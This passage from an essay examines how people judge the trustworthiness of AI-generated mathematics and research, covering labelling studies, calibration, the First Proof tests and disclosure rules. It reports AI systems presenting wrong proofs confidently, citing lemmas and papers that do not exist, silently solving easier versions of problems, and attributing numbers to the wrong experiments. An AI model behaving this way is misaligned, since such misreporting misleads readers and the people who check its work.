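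Labels that describe the check rather than the author are rarer. In 2022 Wingen and colleagues tested a notice explaining that a paper was a preprint, which means the authors had posted it without a journal's peer review. Readers who saw the notice judged the information's credibility more critically. This shows that lay readers can respond to whether a check took place. However, a preprint notice would be a poor guide to recent AI mathematics, because it would apply equally to a proof that nobody had examined and to one that had passed every available Lean checker.

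### Why a label changes trust

Psychologists have proposed that people use a *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more objective than people. An AI label would then raise trust. The German researchers expected this because a chatbot, unlike a scientist, apparently has no opinions or interests. But their participants found the scientist more objective than the chatbot. Landrum and colleagues expected people to see less political bias in advice about freezing eggs to preserve fertility when it came from an AI, but found no difference.

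The German researchers also report that perceived objectivity explains the scientist's advantage in credibility. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because participants rated objectivity and credibility in the same questionnaire, and those who rated one highly nearly always rated the other highly too. Both ratings may reflect a single favourable opinion.

The best evidence for the machine heuristic is the Chinese experiment, where the AI notice made false posts seem more credible. The researchers suggest that readers at first took the notice as a sign of objectivity, but then thought less of the accurate posts because they missed the human expertise and warmth they expect from a good explanation. This account requires the notice to have opposite effects on the two kinds of post. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement, so they moved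 all their ratings towards the middle of the scale. That would raise the low ratings of false posts and lower the high ratings of accurate ones.

Some people may trust machines more because they distrust the human alternative. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Ratings of ChatGPT showed no such pattern, so scepticism about medicine doesn't always come with more trust in AI. Someone who distrusts mathematicians or journals might still prefer a result from a machine, but none of these studies tested that.

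The opposite explanation, that people discount work by machines, fits more of the results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which studies suspicions of AI authorship in book reviews, describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust because people considered it less legitimate, even if they had already suspected it. Before large language models, people also preferred news articles they thought a person had written, even when readers who didn't know the source had found a computer's articles more credible.

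Readers could discount AI work because they expect more mistakes, think it took less effort, or feel that using AI is improper. These reasons are hard to separate. In their experiment, Niszczota and Conway found that ratings of accuracy, trust and moral acceptability all correlated with one another at about 0.8. They point out that people may disapprove of delegating research to a language model because they doubt its results. If so, the disapproval could fade as the results improve.

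Some apparent discounting of AI could also be a preference for people. Comparing only an AI label with a human label can't separate the two effects, so a group without a label is useful. Beckmann and colleagues included one in a 2025 study of arguments for vaccination. Readers rated the arguments lower with an AI label than with either a medical expert's label or no label, so the AI label itself lowered ratings in that study.

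The remaining explanation is that readers trust a text because they trust the person whose name appears with it. When they see a professor's name, they infer that somebody qualified vouches for the claims and could be embarrassed if they are wrong. Even specialists respond to such signals. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), which studies AI-assisted scientific writing, cites experiments in which the prestige of an author's institution influenced reviewers' recommendations.

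Readers can have good reasons to rely on a name, such as Litt's for the unit distance proof, but it would be a mistake to give the same weight to a famous person who only praised the theorem. The experiments with "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt" and "Nurse Dobson" can't show whether readers make this mistake. In both, the named source was also the only human one, so the name itself might have added a great deal or nothing.

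### Whether readers over-trust the system

If people generally trusted AI systems too much, one might expect the label "AI-generated" to make a text more credible. It usually does the reverse. The size of the penalty is easier to compare as a share of the distance from the bottom of each rating scale to the top:

| Experiment | What participants rated | AI label compared with | Penalty for the AI label |
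|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of a news article | No label | 4% |
| Sun and colleagues | Trust in health answers | Human professional | 5–6% |
| German sunscreen experiment | Credibility of the information | Named scientist | 7% |
| Landrum and colleagues | Credibility of health advice | Named nurse | 8–10% |
| Matveev and Matveeva | Trust in a science text | No label | 25% |

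The Moscow result is far from the others and comes from a small group of students, so a penalty of 4–10% is a better guess for most readers. That is still evidence against a general tendency to believe something because an AI produced it. The American experiment on policy messages found neither a penalty nor extra trust in AI.

People may still trust AI-labelled texts too much even when they rate them lower. Readers in Sun and colleagues' experiment gave AI-labelled answers 3.82 out of 5, and the German participants gave the chatbot's information almost 5 out of 7. Whether that is too much trust depends on how often such texts are right, which these ratings don't measure. For the same reason, a lower rating isn't necessarily a bias. The schoolteacher can't see that two texts are equally accurate, so if AI-written texts have contained more mistakes in her experience, the label is useful evidence.

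Announcements of AI mathematics also differ from these texts in ways that could reverse the effect. Participants who read "This report was generated by ChatGPT" under a news story learn only where the story came from, while readers of "Our model solved the doughnut colouring conjecture" learn that the system has done something impressive and may have heard about earlier successes. The AI's involvement is also the company's main selling point. Most of the experiments took place between 2023 and 2025, before the large mathematical releases of 2026, so they can't show how those successes changed people's expectations.

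The evidence suggests that people can also trust a system too much because of how well it writes. Participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment slightly preferred GPT-4's answers to the professionals', much as Markowitz's readers found AI-written summaries clearer. An AI label partly offsets this advantage, but only if readers notice it. Reis and colleagues excluded the 9% of people in their second experiment who couldn't identify the stated source afterwards, and Landrum and colleagues also excluded people who got it wrong. Labels probably have less effect outside experiments, where readers include people who don't notice them.

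None of these experiments tests the narrower claim that readers credit the system for reliability that came from the checking. Testing it would require varying what people know about the check and measuring their opinion of the system. The experiments whose labels mention a person come closest, but they measured only opinions of the text, the source or the advice. They show that mentioning a person can make a large difference or none, but they don't show where readers think the reliability came from.

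### The missing experiment on named reviewers

There appears to be no published experiment comparing named with unnamed reviewers of AI-generated research. Niszczota and Conway identified part of this gap in 2023, when they noted that people might object less to AI if a specific, trusted scientist had chosen to use it, though that scientist would be using the AI rather than checking it.

An experiment could fill the gap with a short announcement of a proof. The hard part is to separate a reviewer's name from the other information that usually comes with it, such as her expertise and what she checked. Every version with a reviewer should therefore describe her in the same way, for example as a specialist in colouring problems who doesn't work for the company. The researchers could then randomly assign people to one of six versions:

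| Version | Reviewer's name | What the reviewer checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reviewer mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
| 2 | Not given | Not stated |
| 3 | Given | Not stated |
| 4 | Not given | Pages 1 to 28, line by line |
| 5 | Given | Pages 1 to 28, line by line |
| 6 | Name of a famous mathematician | Nothing; he only calls the theorem important |

Comparing versions 2 and 3, or 4 and 5, would show what the name adds. Comparing 2 with 4 would show what the details add without a name. If version 6 raised belief as much as version 5, readers would be trusting the proof more because of somebody who hadn't checked it. In each group, half the participants should read that an AI produced the proof and half that a mathematician did. This would show whether a reviewer matters more when the proof is attributed to an AI.

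Participants should give the probability that the theorem is true, from 0 to 100%, instead of rating their "trust", so that researchers can compare the answers with probabilities calculated using Bayes' rule. If answers typically vary by about 25 percentage points, 400 people in each of the twelve groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points between any two groups. The total of 4,800 people is only about a quarter more than Wang and colleagues surveyed.

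A second part could test the claim about misplaced credit. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs. Reviewers correctly reject 80 of them, and the company announces the other 20, all correct. One group of participants reads only that all 20 announced proofs were correct, while another also reads about the 80 rejections. Both groups then estimate the chance that the model's next unreviewed proof is correct.

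The second group should answer about 20%. If they answer 90%, they are crediting the model with the reviewers' work, even though they have the information to avoid this mistake. If only the first group gives such a high answer, the problem is that the announcement left out the rejected proofs, and adding a sentence about them would fix it. The first group's high answers wouldn't be irrational, since 20 correct results are some evidence of a good model when nobody mentions the failures.

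The experiment might still underestimate the value of naming a reviewer. Its reviewer is invented, so participants can't look her up and she has no reputation to lose. A better version would use real reviewers, with their permission, and give participants time to search for them online. It would also record how many participants did so, because being able to look up a reviewer is much less useful to readers who never do.

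## Whether trust matches accuracy

The experiments on labels measured how much people trusted a text. To tell whether that was the right amount, researchers also need to know which texts were correct and how confident people were in each one. They can then measure *calibration*, which is how well confidence matches accuracy, and *discrimination*, which is how well people tell correct texts from incorrect ones.

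Suppose a company announces ten proofs, of which six later turn out to be right and four wrong. Four readers had each written down a probability for every proof. (The readers and numbers are invented.)

| Reader | Confidence in the proofs | Average | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% in all ten | 60% | Good | 50% |
| Ben | 95% in the six right ones, 75% in the four wrong ones | 87% | Too trusting | 100% |
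| Chloe | 80% in five, of which four were right; 40% in five, of which two were right | 60% | Good | 71% |
| Dev | 40% in the six right ones, 90% in the four wrong ones | 60% | Bad | 0% |

The last column gives the chance that a reader was more confident in a right proof than in a wrong one, if somebody picks one of each at random. A tie counts as half:

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

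Six correct proofs and four incorrect ones make 24 pairs with one of each. Chloe ranked the correct proof higher in 12 pairs, tied the two in 10, and ranked the incorrect proof higher in 2. Counting each tie as half, she scored 17/24, or 71%. Guessing would give 50% on average.

Ana is well calibrated but can't help anyone decide which proofs to use. Ben is far too trusting, but a colleague who knew this could still rely on his ranking of the proofs. Dev's average confidence exactly matches the share of proofs that are right, but he trusted the wrong ones most. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy is therefore only a first test of calibration.

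A change in average trust is even less informative. If an AI label made everyone 10 points less confident, Ana would become too doubtful and Ben less over-trusting, but neither would get better at telling right from wrong. If Ana learned enough to answer as Chloe does, her discrimination would rise from 50% to 71%, but her average would stay the same. So the finding that a label lowers ratings by 4% of the scale doesn't show whether it makes readers' judgement better or worse.

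### What readers believe about a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and accuracy directly in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. They showed people multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer.

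Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. The model's internal confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than people's judgments did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to sound unsure where the model's internal confidence was low, people's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

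The improvement shows that readers respond to informative expressions of doubt. But rewording the explanations can't help if a model's internal confidence is as high for its wrong proofs as for its right ones. The experiments also used quiz questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence about how people read explanations than about how far people overrate current systems. In research, a proof may also be longer for a good reason, such as a harder theorem.

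Researchers who use AI in their own work may not check its output either. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that helps with systematic literature reviews, which are meant to find and assess all the studies on a question. CoSLR stops at fixed points and waits for a researcher to approve its work. After a short session with it, 22 of 63 postgraduates, researchers and industry professionals said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

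That is 35%, though with so few participants the true figure for similar people could be from about 24% to 47%. The study didn't measure how accurate the summaries were, so we can't tell whether the 22 were too trusting. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and some might check more carefully if their name were going on the paper. But readers of a systematic review assume that a researcher has looked at the evidence. If about a third of researchers approve whatever CoSLR produces, they are as useless as checkers as Ames, the reviewer who approves every proof, and readers can't tell this from the finished review.

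In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) observed 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, who thought aloud while using AI tools to explore the literature. The tools' confident tone made it harder for them to tell which outputs needed the most scrutiny. They also lost trust in the tools easily, so they weren't simply gullible. The study is too small to show how common either reaction is, but it helps explain how someone can distrust a tool in general and still miss its mistakes.

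### Ten problems with hidden answers

The makers of AI systems also have beliefs about whether their systems' results are right, and First Proof provides a rare chance to test those beliefs. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less but had not published the proofs, and they kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems and what happened when the mathematicians tried the best public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, on them.

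According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the test's organisers got confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those of the ninth and tenth were correct. Someone who trusted every confident proof would have been right one time in five. Neither correct proof was entirely new. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed, and Tamara Kolda, who set the tenth, found the main idea of the model's solution in an earlier paper, though she still thought the solution was better than her own.

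Only a specialist would be likely to notice the errors in the wrong answers. Martin Hairer set the first problem, and ChatGPT's answer relied on a note from his website. ChatGPT described the note as containing a detailed proof, but it was only a short sketch. Some answers to the fifth problem cited lemmas that don't exist, and one cited a paper that doesn't exist. The models sometimes solved an easier version of the second problem, and only some of those answers mentioned the change.

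The one clear exception to this confidence was ChatGPT's response to the sixth problem, which stated that it could not answer the question and gave a correct but weaker result instead. Gemini's response to the same problem was presented as a proof but was very vague where the difficult part should have been. A reader who saw both responses could have used ChatGPT's admission as evidence, but readers could not have relied on the models to include such admissions.

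OpenAI did much better with an unreleased model and some human help. On 14 February it posted attempts at all ten problems, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had "a high chance of being correct". Six days later OpenAI reduced the number to at least five. It had thought its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It based its confidence in the remaining five on feedback from experts it didn't name. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey from November, still gives the number of correct solutions as about five.

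One wrong proof in six doesn't show that OpenAI was overconfident. If "a high chance" meant 85%, OpenAI should have expected about one wrong proof in six. If it meant 99%, the chance of at least one wrong proof was only 6%, so the mistake would be a sign of overconfidence. Because OpenAI gave no number, nobody can tell which it was. A company could use the same phrase about every result it announced, and nobody could say that it was badly calibrated.

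OpenAI was probably good at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. If the four attempts it didn't rate highly were all wrong, its ratings put correct proofs above incorrect ones 90% of the time by the measure above. These ratings, which came from people reading the proofs, separated correct from incorrect much better than the public models' tone of voice did. But readers have to rely on OpenAI for the list of which attempts it rated and when, and for some problems it had already chosen the best of several attempts.

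Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, made some of these judgements itself. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that the system gave no solution for four of the ten problems, either printing "No solution found" or running out of time. The experts Google consulted unanimously judged its solutions to five of the other six correct, and judged its solution to Problem 8 correct by five votes to two.

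Aletheia's score of six out of six overstates how far a single answer could be trusted, because Google ran two versions and chose the better answer to each problem. The two versions gave twelve answers in total, and the experts accepted nine. Someone who saw one answer from either version should therefore have been about 75% confident in it. Several of the experts were also partly affiliated with Google. None of the seven experts found an error in the answer to the eighth problem, but they disagreed about whether a sketchy step was too vague for a proof that was supposed to need only minor revisions.

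The organisers also had trouble deciding what was right. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid told Scientific American that one lesson of the first round was how hard it can be to check the results. Daniel Litt, who later checked the unit distance proof, thought the models had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems between them. He said they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", with mistakes that could be buried deep in a tedious calculation.

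### Later rounds, with referees

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 experts graded 39 solutions from four systems. Two or three referees read each solution, which was labelled with an animal name so they didn't know which system had written it. To pass, a solution had to be essentially flawless or need only minor revisions. An error was acceptable only if the referee was confident enough in a specialist's ability to fix it that nobody would need to review the correction.

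Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, a *harness* (software that calls AI models many times and checks their work). Its score is slightly uncertain. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives the top score as six out of ten. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own paper, also reports six, but out of the nine problems it analyses. The organisers' later comparison with the third round implies seven.

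The referees noticed that AI solutions often explained the routine parts of an argument in great detail but rushed through the hardest steps, sometimes citing "standard arguments". This makes it harder for readers to tell sound arguments from unsound ones, because those who take detail as a sign of care would be most impressed by the routine parts, which need the least checking.

In the third round, in October, wrong answers cost marks for the first time. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing got 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that is right with probability $p$ can expect

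$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

from answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is above one half. The systems therefore had a reason to judge their own chances. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, summarise the results, counting a score of at least 0.5 as correct:

| System | Answers submitted | Correct answers | Share correct |
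|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A system's willingness to say "I don't know" is useful, but it doesn't make its other answers reliable. Siege, which Anthropic built around its model Claude Opus 5.5, was the only system that withheld answers. If the five answers it withheld would all have been wrong, withholding them doubled the share of its answers that were right, from 30% to 60%. But two of the five answers it submitted were still wrong, and a random answer from GPT-6 Astra, which never declined, was more likely to be right.

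Humanize used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. First Proof (2026) reports that every Humanize submission contained major errors. The share of correct answers therefore ranged from 0% to 90% across systems on the same ten problems in the same week. A reader who trusted all "AI mathematics" equally would have badly misjudged at least one of these systems.

These percentages are a poor prior for AI proofs in general. Before the second round, the organisers tested candidate problems on several models, which solved none of the ten that made the final list. The problems were harder for AI than a typical lemma of the same length. They also had known answers, so the organisers knew that each had a short proof, whereas nobody knows whether an open conjecture has one.

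### The record by type of check

Aaronson noted in November 2026 that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, but several without one had. A day later, the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most closely examined AI result of the year.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The October release is the largest set of results for which there are figures. OpenAI had Lean proofs for about 300 of the 722 main results, and it withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, by Aaronson's account. If Lean made no difference and the withdrawals were random, there would still be a 20% chance that all three manuscripts lacked a Lean proof. Because a single sign error caused all three withdrawals, they are closer to one event than three, which raises the chance to nearly 60%.

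Retractions also reflect only the mistakes that somebody has found. A paper whose Lean code proves a different theorem from the one the paper states could stay in the record as a success until someone compares the two.

Aaronson's statement is true only if neither Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture nor the empty theorem about gases counts as a certified result that someone had to retract. Leaving out the Collatz case is reasonable, because it exposed a bug within days and nobody went on believing the conjecture was false. But both cases show that false passes happen.

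The record of retractions therefore adds only a little to the main reason for trusting Lean, which is how its kernel works.

Other checks have worse records, although the figures aren't strictly comparable:

| Check | Results that passed | Later found wrong or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own judgement with experts' feedback, February 2026 | 6 proofs | 1 |
| AI agents reviewing their own claims | 206 claims | 20 |
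| OpenAI's October release, without a Lean proof of the main result | About 420 manuscripts | 3 |
| OpenAI's October release, with one | About 300 manuscripts | None |

The second row comes from Jiang and colleagues, who built a harness called Ansatz. In one experiment, they let its AI agents approve their own intermediate claims. A fresh AI reviewer later checked 206 of the 828 approved claims and rejected about one in ten. The 206 weren't a random sample, and a reviewer of the same kind may have missed the same mistakes as the agents, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

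The rate in the third row is less than 1%, far lower than in the first two, but this doesn't show that unformalised manuscripts are the safest. Very few people had read most of the 420 manuscripts, whereas mathematicians around the world were looking at ten First Proof problems whose answers were known.

Checks by AI can also be much more favorable than checks by experts. Ansatz recorded a pass on all ten problems from First Proof's second round, under a criterion that relied mostly on an AI verifier and accepted one partial result. The expert referees had passed six or seven from the best system they saw. Ansatz may be better, but Jiang and colleagues warn that its scores differ from expert validation, and ten passes under its criterion deserve much less trust than ten from expert referees.

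### Error rates in empirical work

Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean, and the known error rates of AI systems there are much higher. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each tackled fifteen open research problems, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. An AI judge checked whether each paper was an honest account of the work behind it, and 21 of them (16%) passed.

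To test whether the agents had made up their results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, an agent might test a method that scores 91% on one dataset and 84% on another, then wrongly report 91% for the second.

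A program that only checks that each reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept between 87% and 95% of the misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right experiment. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, or 92%. But it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable. A reader should therefore trust a number much more if this program approves it, and only slightly less if it doesn't.

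The 16% depends heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different AI model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first judge did. Both judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so their grades were better for comparing agents than for estimating how many papers were sound. In the terms of the ten-proof example, the judges may have had similar discrimination but very different calibration.

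Papers written by people contain errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a program that recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Such inconsistencies are much milder than attaching a number to the wrong experiment, but they show that 100% accuracy is the wrong standard for judging AI-generated research.

Scientists have also rated a system called Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific. It takes a set of data and a goal, and for up to twelve hours it analyses the data, reads papers and proposes hypotheses. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had independent scientists assess 102 statements from its reports, and 79.4% were accurate. The figure hides large differences:

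| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |

Someone who had 79% confidence in every statement would be well calibrated on average, like Ana, but would trust the interpretations much too much. Readers want interpretations most, because they explain what the findings mean. At 79% accuracy per statement, a report with ten statements would have only about a 10% chance of containing no errors, if errors were independent.

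A case from 2023 shows what peer review can miss. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Szymanski and colleagues, described the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mixed and heated powders while software chose the recipes and identified the products from X-ray patterns. The paper reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. *Nature* published it after peer review.

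In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The predictions also assumed that each element in a compound has its own fixed positions in the crystal, but elements often share positions. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with shared positions.

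The A-Lab's team defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. Leeman and colleagues didn't dispute that the robots had made something, but they disagreed with the team about what the samples were and whether they were new. Readers who trusted the paper because it had appeared in *Nature* were relying on a review process that hadn't caught these problems, although specialists could find them in the published data.

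### What public opinion surveys measure

Surveys ask far more people about AI than any of these studies, but they rarely ask about anything that can turn out to be right or wrong. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed thousands of Americans about scientists between 2023 and 2025. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports these averages on a five-point scale:

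| Rating | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56–3.60 |
| Freedom from bias | 2.79 | 3.24–3.31 | 3.24–3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.26–2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85–2.93 |

"AI scientists" here means people who develop AI, not AI systems that do science. The lowest rating was for unintended consequences, and it barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Someone could give AI developers a low score because she worries about what their systems will do to society, and still correctly believe that one of those systems has proved a theorem, a belief that might even increase her worry.

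Political views explained only 2–7% of the differences in how people rated AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. So far, Americans don't seem to judge AI scientists mainly by party. That makes it easier for evidence to change their minds, but it doesn't show that their current opinions are accurate.

Anthropic surveyed its staff and US adults in August about AI itself. *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

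Unlike a rating of trustworthiness, this prediction could prove true or false. But the 91% figure is the share of people who expect the discovery, and it doesn't measure how confident each of them is. If every employee thought the chance was 55%, all of them might answer yes, and the survey result would be 100%. If AI makes such a discovery by 2030, the staff will have been right and most of the public wrong, but even a group that is usually too optimistic could be right about one prediction. The staff know more about unreleased models than the public does, but they also have more reason to hope the models succeed.

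The agreement about current abilities is no better as a test, because both groups could be mistaken. To measure the public's calibration, researchers would have to describe many specific results to people, ask how likely each is to be correct, and compare the answers with what specialists or proof checkers later find. The average answers would matter less than whether people gave higher probabilities to the results that turned out to be correct.

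## Rules proposed for announcing AI results

Readers of an AI announcement usually don't know how many problems the system attempted or how strict the check was. They may also not know whether the checkers were independent of the company or did everything the announcement says they did. In 2026 mathematicians proposed several sets of rules for disclosing some of this information, but AI companies don't have to follow any of them.

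### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met in Leiden in the Netherlands to discuss the use of machines in mathematical research. Over the next eight months, sixteen of the academics involved wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main worldwide organisation, endorsed it. The declaration had more than 130 signatories on the day of publication, according to Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*, and its *Signatories* page later listed 4,443.

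Most of the recommendations are for mathematicians and their organisations. Authors should say in each paper which software and computing resources they used, and follow the principles of open science by making their research open to everyone. Alper and colleagues also say that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. Openness helps the teacher even though she won't run the code herself, because if the code is public, other people can find out whether the check happened as described.

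Alper and colleagues say that credit belongs to people, and that the human authors alone are responsible for a paper's correctness and citations. OpenAI took a different view of credit in August, when it left human names off its ten proofs because a machine had found them. A signature gives readers somebody to ask about a proof, though it doesn't show that the signer has checked it.

The rule for reviewers may be more useful to the teacher. Under it, reviewers who use AI should say how they used it and take responsibility for what they recommend. If the author and the reviewer relied on similar models, both could have missed the same mistake, and readers currently have no way of knowing.

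Alper and colleagues accept press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer review but not a replacement for it. They ask companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of each other. They don't mention failed attempts, so a company could follow every recommendation, announce its 560 best results and never say whether it had tried 800 problems or 4,000.

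### The advisory group's list

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it didn't release the solutions. The company had asked several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, and they decided, with its agreement, to form an independent group instead.

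The group, AGMAI, is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, among them Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who wrote notes on the unit distance proof, and Ravi Vakil, who posted Masullo's draft. AI companies don't pay the members. Another member, Hairer (2026), writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He admits that the companies can ignore the group.

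More than 600 people replied when the group asked mathematicians how companies should release results. On 29 September it published its advice in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then gives rules for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, he or she should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should:

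- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- put the paper in a repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes
- produce a formal proof as far as possible, and say clearly what it covers
- search the literature and cite the papers where the ideas first appeared
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve

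The last item deals with the number of attempts, and the words "comparable difficulty" matter. Suppose a company tries 1,000 famous problems and solves 12, and tries 3,000 obscure ones and solves 360. (The split is invented.) Its success rate is about 9% overall, but 1.2% for the famous problems and 12% for the obscure ones. A reader who knew only the totals would greatly overestimate the model's chance of solving the next famous problem.

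If a company repairs a proof after a critic finds a gap, an outside repository lets anyone compare the two versions and prevents the company from quietly replacing the first. The statement about the formal proof shows readers how strong the check was and which results it covered.

The literature search helps people judge how much of the idea was new. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. Someone who knows where the trick came from can admire how the model applied it without thinking the model invented it.

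The prompts, time and cost are mostly evidence about the system. A proof that cost $10 million is no more likely to be right than one that cost $2,000, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the model can do cheaply.

Under the list for the initial release, companies don't have to name the people who checked a proof or say who pays them. A company could therefore satisfy the list without telling readers whether its reviewers were independent. That is a serious omission for results without a formal proof, where readers depend on reviewers most.

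### How two releases compare

OpenAI published its October results a week after the group's advice and said it had drawn on it. Its August release came before the group existed, so the table shows what changed, not whether that release broke any rules.

| What the group asks for | August: ten results | October: 372 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | An internal version of Astra | Only "an internal frontier model" |
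| Summary of reasoning | For each result | For ten problems |
| Time or cost | Less than $2,000 per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average |
| Repository outside the company's control | No | No |
| Formal proof | For all ten | For about 300 main results |
| Number of attempts | Not given | About 4,000 |

The October release gave more information about the number of attempts, which Willison had noticed was missing in August, but less about each result. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published prompts only for the ten problems that had reasoning summaries. They also object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because the summaries are compressed accounts of what the model tried.

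OpenAI put the papers in its own GitHub repository, with a procedure for revising them, and said it was still looking at alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. It also promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases.

OpenAI's October announcement mentions that the company consulted the "independent" group, whose published task was to advise on how to release the results. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Gowers, Wood and the others had checked the results. An announcement that mentions advisers should say whether any of them reviewed the mathematics.

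### A registry for Lean proofs

Even when a proof "was checked in Lean", somebody still needs to confirm that the code proves the advertised theorem. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) introduces a public registry for this purpose. It opened in August and accepts proofs by people, AI or both. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, helped set it up, and Tao sits on its scientific advisory board.

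A submission to Palomar contains a challenge file that states the theorem in Lean, the proof, a description of the result in ordinary mathematical language, and other disclosures. Palomar first compares the proof with the challenge file using comparator, the program that Lean's manual recommends for unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Palomar then uses a large language model to assess whether the description appears to match the Lean statement and whether the submission meets the registry's minimum standards.

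Palomar registers a fixed snapshot of the code, so an author can't change the proof afterwards without making a new entry. A company also doesn't run the final test on its own work, which greatly reduces doubt about whether the check happened. Palomar addresses most of Buzzard's four questions about Lean proofs well, but it relies on a language model alone for the first, whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one.

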